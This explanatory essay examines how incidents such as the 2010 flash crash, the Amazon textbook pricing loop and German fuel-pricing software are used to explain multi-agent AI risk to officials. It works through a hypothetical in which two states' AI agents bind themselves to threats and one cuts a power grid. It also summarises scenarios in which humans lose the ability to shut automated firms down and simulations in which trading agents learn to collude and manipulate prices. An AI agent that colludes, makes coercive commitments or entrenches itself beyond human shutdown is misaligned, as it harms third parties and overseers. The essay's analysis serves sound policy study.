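# Using present-day incidents to explain multi-agent AI risk to policymakers

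## Conflict between AI agents and the use of incidents to explain it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human direction. It may book a trip, trade shares or run a firm's purchasing on behalf of a person, firm or state, which researchers call its principal. Many newer agents are language-model agents, which use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to make decisions. As agents spread, they interact with one another, and some researchers think these interactions are dangerous in themselves. They use the term multi-agent risk for a risk that arises from the interaction of several AI agents and would not arise in the same way from one alone. The result may be a disaster even if each agent does exactly what its principal wants, just as a bank run can happen without any depositor being dishonest.

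The most serious harms that multi-agent AI could cause have not happened. People who want governments to prepare for them therefore point to past events, such as the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. Their argument is only as strong as the link between the event and the harm it is meant to illustrate.

### Three ways for agents to fail together

The usual way of dividing the subject comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025), a technical report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area. The report divides cases by whether people want a given group of agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals overlap.

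Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together successfully. Traffic can flow safely if everyone drives on the left or if everyone drives on the right, but a driver who keeps left can collide with one who keeps right, even though both want to get home safely. Agents have the same goal in this sense only if they succeed or fail together, as teammates do, so two agents competing for a prize that only one can win do not have the same goal.

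Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals fail to reach an outcome that would leave some of them better off and none worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant does this, the restaurants will be fully booked but half empty, and all the diners would have been better off with one booking each.

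Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others, in a setting where people wanted the agents to compete. For example, two petrol stations on the same road might each use pricing software that has learned not to undercut the other. Drivers would then pay more, even though the stations' managers had never spoken to each other.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable. The most serious warnings are therefore about catastrophic agent conflict, which is large-scale harm from threats, failed bargaining or escalation between capable AI agents with different principals or goals.

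### A catastrophic conflict, step by step

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, draws most of its ideas about conflict between AI agents from the academic study of war. It does not combine these ideas into a single story, but they fit into one easily enough.

Suppose that two neighbouring states claim the same offshore gas field. Each has handed the dispute to an AI agent that serves its government faithfully and can either negotiate or disable the other country's power grid. The field is worth d = 100 to either side, open conflict would do c = 20 of damage to each, and the first state's chance of winning is p = 0.6. Clifton writes the value of fighting as pd − c for the first side and (1 − p)d − c for the second. With these invented numbers, fighting is worth 40 to the first state and 20 to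 the second, so any division that gives the first state between 40 and 80 leaves both at least as well off as a fight would. If the field can't be divided, the two sides can draw lots at the same odds, or let a war simulator that both trust pick the winner, an idea Clifton borrows from the political scientist Robert Powell. On these assumptions, sensible agents would seem to have no reason to fight.

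Private information can prevent a settlement. Each agent knows things about its own strength that the other cannot see, and each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither can simply believe what the other says. Suppose the first agent estimates its own chance of winning at 0.9 and the second estimates its own at 0.6. The first then expects 70 from a fight and the second expects 40. Together they want 110 out of a field worth 100, so no division will satisfy both, even though neither has made an error of reasoning. In general, no settlement is possible when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than 2c/d, which here is 0.4.

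The first agent now threatens to cut off the second state's electricity unless it gives up its claim by Friday. Carrying out such a threat would ordinarily hurt the one who made it, for example by provoking retaliation, so the target may call the bluff. An agent can avoid this problem if it can bind itself to the threat. It might modify its own program, or create a successor that cannot back down. Clifton compares this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window for the other to see. In his version, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. The first to throw out the wheel has the advantage, so both sides hurry to commit, which Clifton calls a commitment race. If the second agent has meanwhile bound itself never to give in to threats,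 neither agent can back down. The first agent cuts off the electricity on Friday, although neither government wanted that outcome, and the second agent then responds.

Inside a country, some authority would probably have stepped in. Courts enforce contracts, and the law does not usually let people arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. Clifton gives this as an example of a commitment that societies refuse to support. Two states have no such court above them. Their own officials might still shut the AI agents down, but *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide harms from AI, helps explain why they might not manage it. In its main story, "The Production Web", companies hand their management over to software because competitors who do so work faster. The automated firms come to trade largely with one another. People eventually see that the arrangement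 is harming them, but by then they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot agree on when or how to shut them down.

The Production Web is a different kind of catastrophe from the quarrel over the gas field, because none of those firms threatens another. It gives a believable account of how people gradually lose the ability to switch AI systems off while getting real benefits from them. A shorter story by Critch and Russell is closer to diplomacy. Governments adopt an AI mediator that learns to please the staff who use it. It produces ever more complicated agreements until no country can conduct its foreign affairs without it, and wars slowly become more frequent.

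Clifton cautions that real systems may rely on a tangle of rules of thumb and bargain nothing like the rational players in a model, and that several of the machine abilities that make the scenario worse could also prevent it. Openness, for example, may let a state discover its neighbour's doomsday device before anybody switches it on, but it can also encourage reckless commitments, since throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken only works if the other driver can see it. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems, if robust, might handle a crisis better than human leaders do, since they can take in more information and weigh more outcomes. These doubts do not undermine the claim that, if bargaining does fail, the losses may grow enormously with the capabilities of those who were bargaining.

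### Why the scenario is hard to show to an official

An official who hears about the gas field will want to know when something like it last happened, but there is no such case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the study by Hammond and colleagues, acknowledges that most of the dynamics in question "have not yet emerged".

No one is to blame in the usual way, either. Each agent did what its government wanted and each developer delivered a working product, but the two agents together caused damage. Critch and Russell's first class of harm is harm for which no one is uniquely accountable. Rules about accidents tend to presuppose that one party is. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objected that the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious AI incidents assumed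 a single system was behind each incident. Good records do not entirely solve the problem. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Quebec institute Mila, cites a study of failed tasks in multi-agent systems in which state-of-the-art AI identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time and the faulty step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the logs and remained unsure about 15 to 30% of the cases.

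Officials also want to know how often an event occurs, and for catastrophic agent conflict the only numbers are opinions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts over three rounds about 24 risks, including multi-agent risk. On average, the panel gave each risk a more than 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, even with practical countermeasures in place. Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as a summary of expert belief and warn that small changes to the wording of the severity scale could move a risk across a threshold. Their scale also counts a financial loss above 100 billion dollars as catastrophic. A large enough market failure would qualify, so the panel's estimate cannot be used as the probability of something like the gas-field scenario.

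Company research did little to fill the gap in the years before the Foundation's report. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none specifically about multi-agent safety. The count is more than two years old and excludes unpublished work, but the reasoning that accompanied it is less dated. Delaney and colleagues saw few incentives for companies to work in this area and thought it might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities took it up. Advocates therefore have a reason to approach governments but are short of evidence to present.

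### From vignettes to incidents

Hammond and colleagues responded by trying to ground each risk, wherever possible, in real events, earlier research or new experiments. They described the vignettes of catastrophe by Critch and Russell, among others, as illuminating, but said their own examples would be more concrete and "at a more modest scale". Their case studies include the flash crash, prices at German petrol stations, and simulated military crises with language models in command.

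The report is primarily a technical taxonomy with a list of research problems, rather than a piece of advocacy. It almost entirely leaves out the benefits of multi-agent systems, as its authors acknowledge. Its political purpose appears in the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, which offers the report as a basis for policymakers too. The report has more than forty authors, but a note on the first page states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, so it would be an overstatement to tell a minister that forty scientists stand behind a particular comparison.

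*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) used this approach before the report did, in more or less complete form. Maas, a legal scholar in Copenhagen, started from a theory that Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully follow, with no slack between them. Maas argued that many AI systems fit this description. He then moved from flash crashes in financial markets to a "flash war", the defence analyst Paul Scharre's term for an unexpected escalation between competing systems.

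Maas also raised what is still one of the better objections to arguing from incidents, which is that an "anecdotal reliance on familiar accidents" would lead people to misunderstand failures in networks of AI systems and to underestimate how large they can get. He had factory robots, self-driving cars and malfunctioning chatbots in mind, but his point isn't limited to those. He added that there may be few warning shots, because it can be unclear what a near-accident in an opaque system would look like. If so, advocates can cite only the incidents that happened to be visible, which are not necessarily the ones that matter.

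Others made parts of the argument in the following years. The introduction to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists driving on highways and scheduling meetings alongside peace and pandemic preparedness as problems of cooperation, which connects small cases to large ones without using an incident. In June 2023, Critch and Russell cited the flash crash as a real instance of harm for which nobody in particular was responsible, just before turning to fiction. That December, Hammond (2023) gave a short talk, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which has the same title as the later report. He went through the three failure modes and asked the audience for ideas about tests to propose to Britain's new AI Safety Institute. His only example was a hypothetical conflict that private information causes and that then escalates, with no truce holding because neither side can credibly promise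 to keep it. The February 2025 report added case studies to the same taxonomy.

The Foundation's own staff now use the strategy most regularly. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) relied mainly on a comparison with merchant shipping, where vessels carry trackers and follow rules for avoiding collisions. Five months later, with Anwar as a third author, they led with German fuel prices and the flash crash. Outside the Foundation, Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, writes that the risks "are not theoretical" and supports this with one laboratory experiment and, again, the flash crash. She thanks Bieńkiewicz for reviewing the brief. The small size of this group may partly explain why the same few examples recur.

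In February 2025 the Foundation conceded that most of the dynamics lay in the future. In January 2026 Fernández Ashman and colleagues wrote that some of the most serious risks were "already emerging". These statements, made eleven months apart, do not strictly contradict each other, but a careful official could notice the change of tone and may ask which incident explains it. The answer should be an incident in which the interaction between agents caused the damage.

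### The interaction test

Hammond and colleagues exclude from their report any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar limit, covering failures between two or more agents and treating those of single agents as background. Hammond and colleagues wrote their rule to set the scope of their report, but it can also help judge incidents, meaning events that occurred outside a designed experiment and that caused harm or could have. The interaction test is whether the event would have happened in essentially the same way with only one of the agents present. If it would have, the event is not evidence of multi-agent risk, though it may be alarming and well worth a regulator's time.

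Some examples in current use do badly on this test. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite the Russian network Pravda as an example of multi-agent harm. Pravda planted pro-Kremlin narratives that several AI models then repeated as fact. A single model that had absorbed the same material would have repeated it to its users just as readily. Having more models widened the audience, but as described, the models did not need to interact. Pricing software is a better candidate, since one seller cannot keep a market's prices up while the others undercut it.

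Even the restaurant example passes the test only when the harm comes from many assistants hoarding tables against one another. If a single assistant reserves every table in town, it harms the other diners by itself, and the example fails. The word "essentially" leaves room for argument in cases like this, so an advocate should expect to be challenged.

Companies and regulators mostly examine AI models one at a time, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that evaluating a model in isolation cannot assess miscoordination, conflict or collusion. An incident that passes the test is a concrete reason to examine agents together, though it may not resemble the quarrel over the gas field. For example, programs that trade too fast for one another can cause a crash without any demand, threat or failed bargain.

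### Illustration, existence proof and estimate

People may cite an incident for any of three purposes, and much of the confusion in this area comes from switching between them.

They may only want to help a listener picture how a mechanism works. An example used this way does not have to be true. The game of Chicken illustrates a commitment race well whether or not two drivers ever threw out their steering wheels, and the Production Web is an honest illustration because Critch and Russell label it as fiction.

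An existence proof is meant to show that the mechanism operates in real systems. One case is enough, provided that the event took place, the agents' interaction caused it, and no simpler explanation accounts for it. Nugteren makes this kind of claim when she calls the risks "not theoretical", and a single sound example could justify it, but only for the mechanism in that example. The gas-field scenario requires an agent to commit to a threat and carry it out, and proof that pricing programs can keep prices high does not show that an agent will do this.

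Estimating how likely a catastrophe is requires far more evidence. Ten known incidents in ten thousand encounters between agents would imply a much higher rate than ten in ten billion, and no source cited here gives the number of encounters. Even a perfect record of incidents at petrol stations would give only the rate at which their software colludes. To use that rate to estimate the risk of a catastrophe involving two states' agents and a power grid, someone would have to show that it also applies to agents with different abilities and goals, in situations where much more is at stake.

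## Using the 2010 flash crash accurately

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The crash is especially useful as an example of multi-agent risk because investigators could reconstruct it from records that time trades to the second, so advocates have little excuse for describing it inaccurately.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, on 30 September 2010 after almost five months of work. The SEC regulates US share trading, and the CFTC regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.

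### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The market was already falling, and investors were worried about Greek government debt. According to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010), the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was down 1.78% at 2:00 p.m. and 4.35% at 2:40.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press later named as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, and selling it protects a company against a fall in the price of shares it already owns. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It had sold as many contracts once in the previous year, over more than five hours, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes.

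Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. Within minutes these programs were trying to sell what they had just bought. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

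By then few other buyers were left, and the high-frequency programs traded with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in the E-mini, but ended up holding only about 200 more than at the start. The SEC and CFTC staff likened this to a game of hot potato.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to climb.

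For about a quarter of an hour, some individual shares traded at absurd prices. Many high-frequency firms' systems had paused when prices began to move so violently, and some of those firms then left the market. Ordinary investors' orders were filled at "stub quotes", the extremely low bids and high offers that dealers post when they do not want to trade. Shares in some well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down 998.5 points on the day, or about 9%. By 3:00 most shares were back at sensible prices. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

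### How the selling could feed on itself

In a feedback loop, a process's output becomes its input, so a change can grow with each round. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), published the day after the official report, identified the 9% rule as such a loop. The program's sales raised the trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

The rule calls for selling 9,000 contracts if the market traded 100,000 in the previous minute, and 18,000 if it traded 200,000. Doubling the sales would be reasonable if the extra volume came from more people wanting to buy, but it may include no new buyers at all. A contract that passes through ten programs in a few seconds adds ten trades to the volume, even though it is still a single contract that someone has to buy and hold. The selling program doubles its sales in either case because its rule counts only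 volume.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this loop depends on the other traders. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading, including the sale itself. In the next minute, the program sells 0.09 × m more contracts as a result. If every buyer keeps what it buys, m is 1 and the effect soon fades. In that case, 9,000 sales lead to 810 extra sales, and those lead to 73. For the selling to grow on its own, m has to exceed 1/0.09, or about 11. If m is 12, 9,000 sales lead to 9,720, and those lead to almost 10,500. These values of m are invented, and the calculation leaves out prices and news, but it suggests that the program's selling could not have kept growing on its own without other traders trading its contracts among themselves. On this account, the crash passes the interaction test.

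The loop cannot fully explain the crash, because the same program was selling under the same rule during both the fall and the recovery. Its order began at 2:32 and took 20 minutes, so it was still selling at about 2:50, when prices had been rising for several minutes. The difference was that buyers came back. In the 23-minute rebound, traders buying E-minis to hold for a while bought more than 110,000 of them, over 12 times as many as in the same minutes of the three previous days.

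### The dispute over causes

In a June 2010 survey, before the regulators reported, over 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed the day's volatility mainly on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading".

The regulators gave a more complicated account, in which a large order reached a market where traders were nervous and buyers already scarce, and automated trading then made things worse. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". But the company that owns the Chicago exchange had found no evidence that high-frequency trading played a part in the crash in its own futures market, and thought that automated trading had helped to steady that market. Its review was not independent, since it ran the market.

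The most detailed evidence on this point comes from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017), which used records identifying the account behind each trade in the E-mini and classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 traded over 1,455,000 contracts on 6 May, almost a third of the day's total, but rarely held more than about 3,000 between them. The mutual fund's order was 25 times that size, so the traders were not going to absorb it and could do little more than pass it on.

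Kirilenko and colleagues found that these accounts traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding "immediacy" ahead of others. When a price is about to fall, a fast program can take the last good bids, leaving slower sellers with worse ones. This costs the slower sellers very little on most days, but on 6 May the market was running out of bids.

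This finding is more interesting for the study of multi-agent risk than a rogue program would have been. A supervisor watching those 16 accounts on 5 May would have seen roughly the behaviour that did damage the next day, when the programs were the same but the order and the state of the market had changed.

In April 2015, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had modified commercial trading software to place and withdraw orders very quickly. Shortly before the crash, he used it for "spoofing", which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to create a false impression of supply or demand. His sell orders came to about $200 million, and he replaced or changed them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC held him at least "significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buy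 and sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

Sarao's guilt does not establish how much of the crash he caused. The journalist John Bates compared blaming him to blaming lightning for a fire, and the comparison is fair, since a sound market should withstand manipulation by one trader. Spoofing also depends on interaction, because it works only if other traders or their programs respond to the false orders. But Sarao's case makes the flash crash a poor example of harm without a wrongdoer, which is how Critch and Russell used it. An official who remembers the headlines will bring him up, so the advocate should mention him first.

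The explanations are partly compatible. False orders could have helped thin out the market, the mutual fund's order could have overwhelmed the remaining buyers, and the high-frequency programs could have sped up the fall. Nobody can rerun the afternoon with one of these removed, so how much each contributed will probably stay in dispute.

### Two retellings

Hammond and colleagues present the 2010 flash crash as a case study and distinguish between causing the crash and contributing to it. In their account, the trading programs made a bad situation worse, which is roughly all the evidence supports.

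Fernández Ashman and colleagues had less room in their article about the EU's rules for reporting AI incidents. They wrote that automated trading systems "reacted to each other" and that prices collapsed by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. Both statements are defensible, but the article does not mention the mutual fund's order, Greek debt, or the recovery. Someone who knew the event only from this passage would probably believe that AI systems had destroyed a trillion dollars. Most of that value was back within half an hour, and about half of the S&P 500's fall to its lowest point had taken place before 2:40, during an ordinary bad day.

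Fernández Ashman and colleagues use the crash to show that an incident can arise from many rapid interactions rather than from a single event. The official account fits that purpose poorly too, because it begins with a single event, at 2:32. The crash would serve them better as an example of how one company's order caused problems across the market because of how other systems handled it.

The article also misses an argument by leaving out the recovery. Near the end, it mentions legal experts who want "kill switches or circuit breakers" for systems of interacting AI. A circuit breaker is a rule or mechanism that automatically halts activity when a limit is crossed, and the five-second pause in Chicago is perhaps the best-known example of one that seems to have worked.

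An accurate account can be almost as short. A briefing could say that in May 2010, a large automated order to sell futures contracts entered an already volatile market. Trading programs bought and resold the contracts to one another while prices fell 5 or 6% in minutes, and prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

### The rules that followed

Regulators acted before they had an explanation. In May, the exchanges filed proposals and the chairman of the SEC described them to Congress. Under the proposals, if the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by more than 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop across the US market for five minutes. The SEC approved the rule on 10 June, five weeks after the crash and more than three months before the official report. On 10 September it extended the rule to companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded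 funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share.

They could move this quickly because the rule did not depend on who was right about the causes. A pause gives people time to check their data and find buyers, whether the trouble came from a badly executed order, a spoofer or many trading programs reacting at once. However, the evidence that pauses work was thin. The E-mini began to recover after its pause, but that is one case, and bargain-hunters might have arrived at 2:46 anyway.

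A harder test came on 24 August 2015. By then, price bands had replaced the original rule. Each share had a range that moved with its recent price, and trading halted for five minutes if it stayed at the edge of that range for 15 seconds. That morning the market opened sharply lower, and the system halted trading more than a thousand times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. The prices of many funds diverged from the value of the investments they held.

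The halts may well have made this worse. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its contents because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They cannot do this while trading in the fund is suspended, and they can hardly judge what the fund is worth while some of the shares inside it are suspended too. The 2010 pause stopped a single contract that the rest of the market used as a price reference, whereas in 2015 hundreds of separate pauses affected securities whose prices depended on one another. An advocate who cites 2010 in favour of circuit breakers for AI agents should also know about 2015, because pausing agents that rely on one another's services could cause the same difficulty.

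### Whether today's agents would behave alike

The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash followed fairly simple rules. The mutual fund's selling program counts as an AI agent only if the term covers any program that pursues a goal with little supervision. Officials will want to know what systems that learn or reason would do in its place.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in 2026 without adopting its views, tested two kinds of AI investor. The setting was a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom had to decide whether to take their money out early or stay. Those who left received 1. The fund had to sell assets at a loss to pay them, at the expense of those who stayed. If W investors left, each of the others received

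2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, stands for the strength of the economy.

When θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody else leaves, which is more than the 1 from leaving. If 20 others leave, staying also pays 1. If all 29 others leave, staying pays about 0.79, so the last investor should leave too. It therefore makes sense to do what the others do, as in a bank run. In the experiment, this was true for θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range leaving is always better, and above it staying is.

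The first kind of investor used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. After 500,000 rounds of practice, these investors all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The second kind were language-model agents, 30 separate copies of the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, each with the same instructions. They agreed when one choice was plainly better, but when the right choice depended on what the others did, some left and others stayed.

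Anand and colleagues had a second language model analyse the first model's written reasoning. At θ = 0.55, some agents expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone, and stayed. Others expected caution, or gave the rest of the group a 50/50 chance of staying, and left. Their calculations were generally right, but they had no shared basis for predicting what the others would do.

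Other versions of the experiment cast doubt on the conclusion that learning programs stampede and language models do not. In one, θ was the probability that the fund paid out at all, so staying earned either 2 or nothing before the cost of other people's withdrawals. The average was the same as before, and the language models behaved almost exactly as they had. The Q-learning investors came to leave far too often, even when staying was better whatever the others did, because of how they learn. Each time the fund paid nothing, an investor's estimate of the value of staying dropped by a tenth. An estimate of 1.2 falls to 1.08 after one bad result and 0.97 after a second, below the safe payment of 1. The investor then stops staying, except in occasional trials that become rarer with time, so it has little chance to discover its mistake.

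In another version, each investor saw only a private, slightly inaccurate reading of θ, and the two kinds of investor swapped behavior. The language models all reasoned that the others would leave if their readings fell below some threshold, and they settled on nearly the same threshold. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 left, but only because their readings differed. Small differences in readings were also enough to stop the Q-learning investors from moving as a block.

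Real investors seldom all know the same exact number, so the version with private readings, in which the language models reasoned alike, is arguably more realistic. If bad news lowered all their readings together, the models would presumably all exit at once. These results don't amount to a forecast of a flash crash, because the game has no stream of prices or trading volume for a program to follow, the models played it only once, and all 30 were copies of one model that is now well over a year old.

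Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) modelled a learning program, a Q-learning trader, in a market with moving prices and rational investors. They found a feedback loop rather like that of 2010, in which the program's demand depends on its recent returns and its own trading affects those returns. Prices became more volatile, but in some conditions the investors were still better off on average because the program took on risks they wanted to shed.

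Goldstein (2026), in a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, reported a less benign result from simulations in which trading programs learned to collude and manipulate prices without being told to. In other work that Goldstein presented alongside it, programs that could plan ahead learned to buy together until they created a bubble and then sell together, causing something like a crash. According to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Luohan Academy's abstract of this research, these strategies emerge when many other traders engage in "feedback trading", buying because prices are rising and selling because they are falling.

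These programs are more like Sarao than like the mutual fund's seller, because they profit from traders whose reactions are easy to predict. They are also simulations, and nobody has shown that any real crash happened this way. Still, they give officials a reason to doubt that better trading software will end such crashes.

### What an advocate can claim

The flash crash supports the claim that automated systems can turn a local shock into a general one within minutes, even when most of them behave much as usual. The trading records support this, and it holds under any of the competing explanations, including the one that assigns Sarao a large role.

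The crash also supports the claim that examining each system separately is not enough. In a calm market, a test of the 9% rule would have shown an unremarkable and fairly sensible program. The danger came from that rule combined with a thin market and traders who could multiply the volume without adding buyers, and no single firm could see the whole combination.

An advocate can more cautiously say that some safeguards have to be automatic, because people could not have agreed on a response in the 15 seconds between 2:45:13 and 2:45:28. The events of 2015 are a reason to design such safeguards for the whole system, and it would be rash to promise an official that they will work the first time.

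The case does not support the claim that AI caused the crash. People chose the sell order and the rule for executing it, a person placed the false orders, and fears about Greece had been pushing prices down all day. Markets also broke down before trading was so fast. Gao and Mizrach studied US shares from 1993 to 2011 and found breakdowns every year, with no unusual number in 2010.

The flash crash also can't be used to predict that today's AI agents would behave as the trading programs of 2010 did. In *Ex Machina*, changing what the investors knew was enough to reverse which of the two kinds of investor moved together, and the 2010 programs were simpler than either kind.

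Finally, the flash crash is not evidence for the threats and failed bargaining in the gas-field scenario. The trading programs only bought and sold under rules their owners had given them, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards.

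## Using cases of pricing algorithms

Advocates who want an example closer to daily life than the flash crash often use pricing software, and two cases are popular. In April 2011, two booksellers' programs pushed the price of a biology textbook on Amazon above $23 million. From 2017, German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software began to earn more on each litre. Software raised prices in both cases, but the booksellers' programs did so by mistake and earned their owners nothing. If economists have read the evidence correctly, the petrol stations' software worked as intended, and drivers paid more as a result.

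### The $23.7 million textbook

A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book by Peter Lawrence that had gone out of print. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, also offered new ones. Profnath was asking $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price as $2,198,177.95.

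Eisen's blog post *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) describes how he kept reloading the page until he saw the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268.

Anyone can check this against the prices Eisen wrote down. Starting from bordeebook's $2,198,177.95, two rounds give $3,536,675, which is within a dollar of the price he saw at the end of his second day. Ten rounds give about $23.7 million, within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. He had been watching since 8 April, according to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), so the programs were completing about one round a day.

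By the same arithmetic, if bordeebook had started at around $135, the price it later returned to, it would have needed about 41 rounds to reach $2.2 million. At one round a day, the two programs had probably been raising their prices for nearly six weeks before anyone at Berkeley looked for the book.

The textbook case passes the interaction test about as clearly as a real event can, because neither rule could have kept raising the price against a seller whose own price stayed fixed. If a human rival had asked $100, profnath's program would have settled at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. Two programs that both followed profnath's rule would have lowered the price slowly, taking about 200 rounds to halve it. As Eisen pointed out, the price climbs without limit only when the two factors multiply to more than 1. The selling program in the flash crash had a similar threshold.

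The incident also required no intelligence. Each program multiplied one number by another, with no limit on the result. Victor Rosenman, whose company sold pricing software, told CNN that a simple price ceiling would have prevented the incident, and that leaving one out was "a very basic mistake".

Eisen guessed that profnath had the book and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. He thought Bordeebook did not have it and was relying on its many good reviews to attract a buyer, while charging enough to cover the cost of buying a copy elsewhere if an order came in. An advocate can state the two factors with confidence but should present the motives as Eisen's theory, because neither the sellers nor Amazon answered CNN's questions.

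On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so at least that rule was still running. By the following Monday CNN found the book listed at $976.98, and Eisen thought the price was climbing again. Somebody had apparently corrected the price without correcting the rules. This rarely told part of the story may be the most useful for an official, because it shows that a person can undo a result and leave the process that produced it intact.

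Some retellings mislabel the episode as a price war or as collusion. Sellers in a price war cut their prices, so CNN's term "robot price war" is wrong. Collusion is also a poor explanation, because a seller will not sell a book for $23 million when it is available second-hand for $35.54. There is no report that any customer paid this price. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that reprints Eisen's post, lists the case as incident 528, but it caused almost no harm. The absurd price makes the story memorable but can also make it hard to take seriously.

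### Software at German petrol stations

Nobody noticed the German petrol case until economists looked for it. Germany collects frequent price data from every petrol station, and by the middle of 2017 software that learns from such data was widely available there. One product, Pricecast Fuel from the Danish company a2i Systems, takes in past sales, competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather. It sets a price, then uses the resulting sales to adjust the next one.

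No public record shows which stations bought such software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) inferred it from three measures of each station's behaviour: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For example, a station might go from four price changes a day to ten and start responding to a rival within minutes. For each measure, the researchers tested every week in a long period as a possible turning point and chose the one with the sharpest difference between before and after. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its three turning points fell within eight weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this standard, and most of the changes dated from the middle of 2017.

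Simply comparing adopters with other stations would have been misleading, because a station that buys new software may also have a better manager or be reacting to a change in the neighbourhood, and either could raise its profits anyway. Assad and colleagues instead used adoption across each station's brand as what economists call an instrumental variable. If a large share of a brand's stations adopted the software, its head office had probably encouraged them, perhaps with training or a subsidy. A head office's decision should have little to do with any one station's circumstances, so higher profits that follow from it are more likely to be caused by the software.

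Assad and colleagues measured profit as the margin between the pump price without tax and the regional wholesale price. Adopters' margins rose on average by 0.7 cents a litre, or about 9%. Adopters with no competitor in their postcode saw no statistically significant change, while those with competitors gained 0.8 cents. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 2.2 cents, or 28%, where both adopted, and did not change where only one did.

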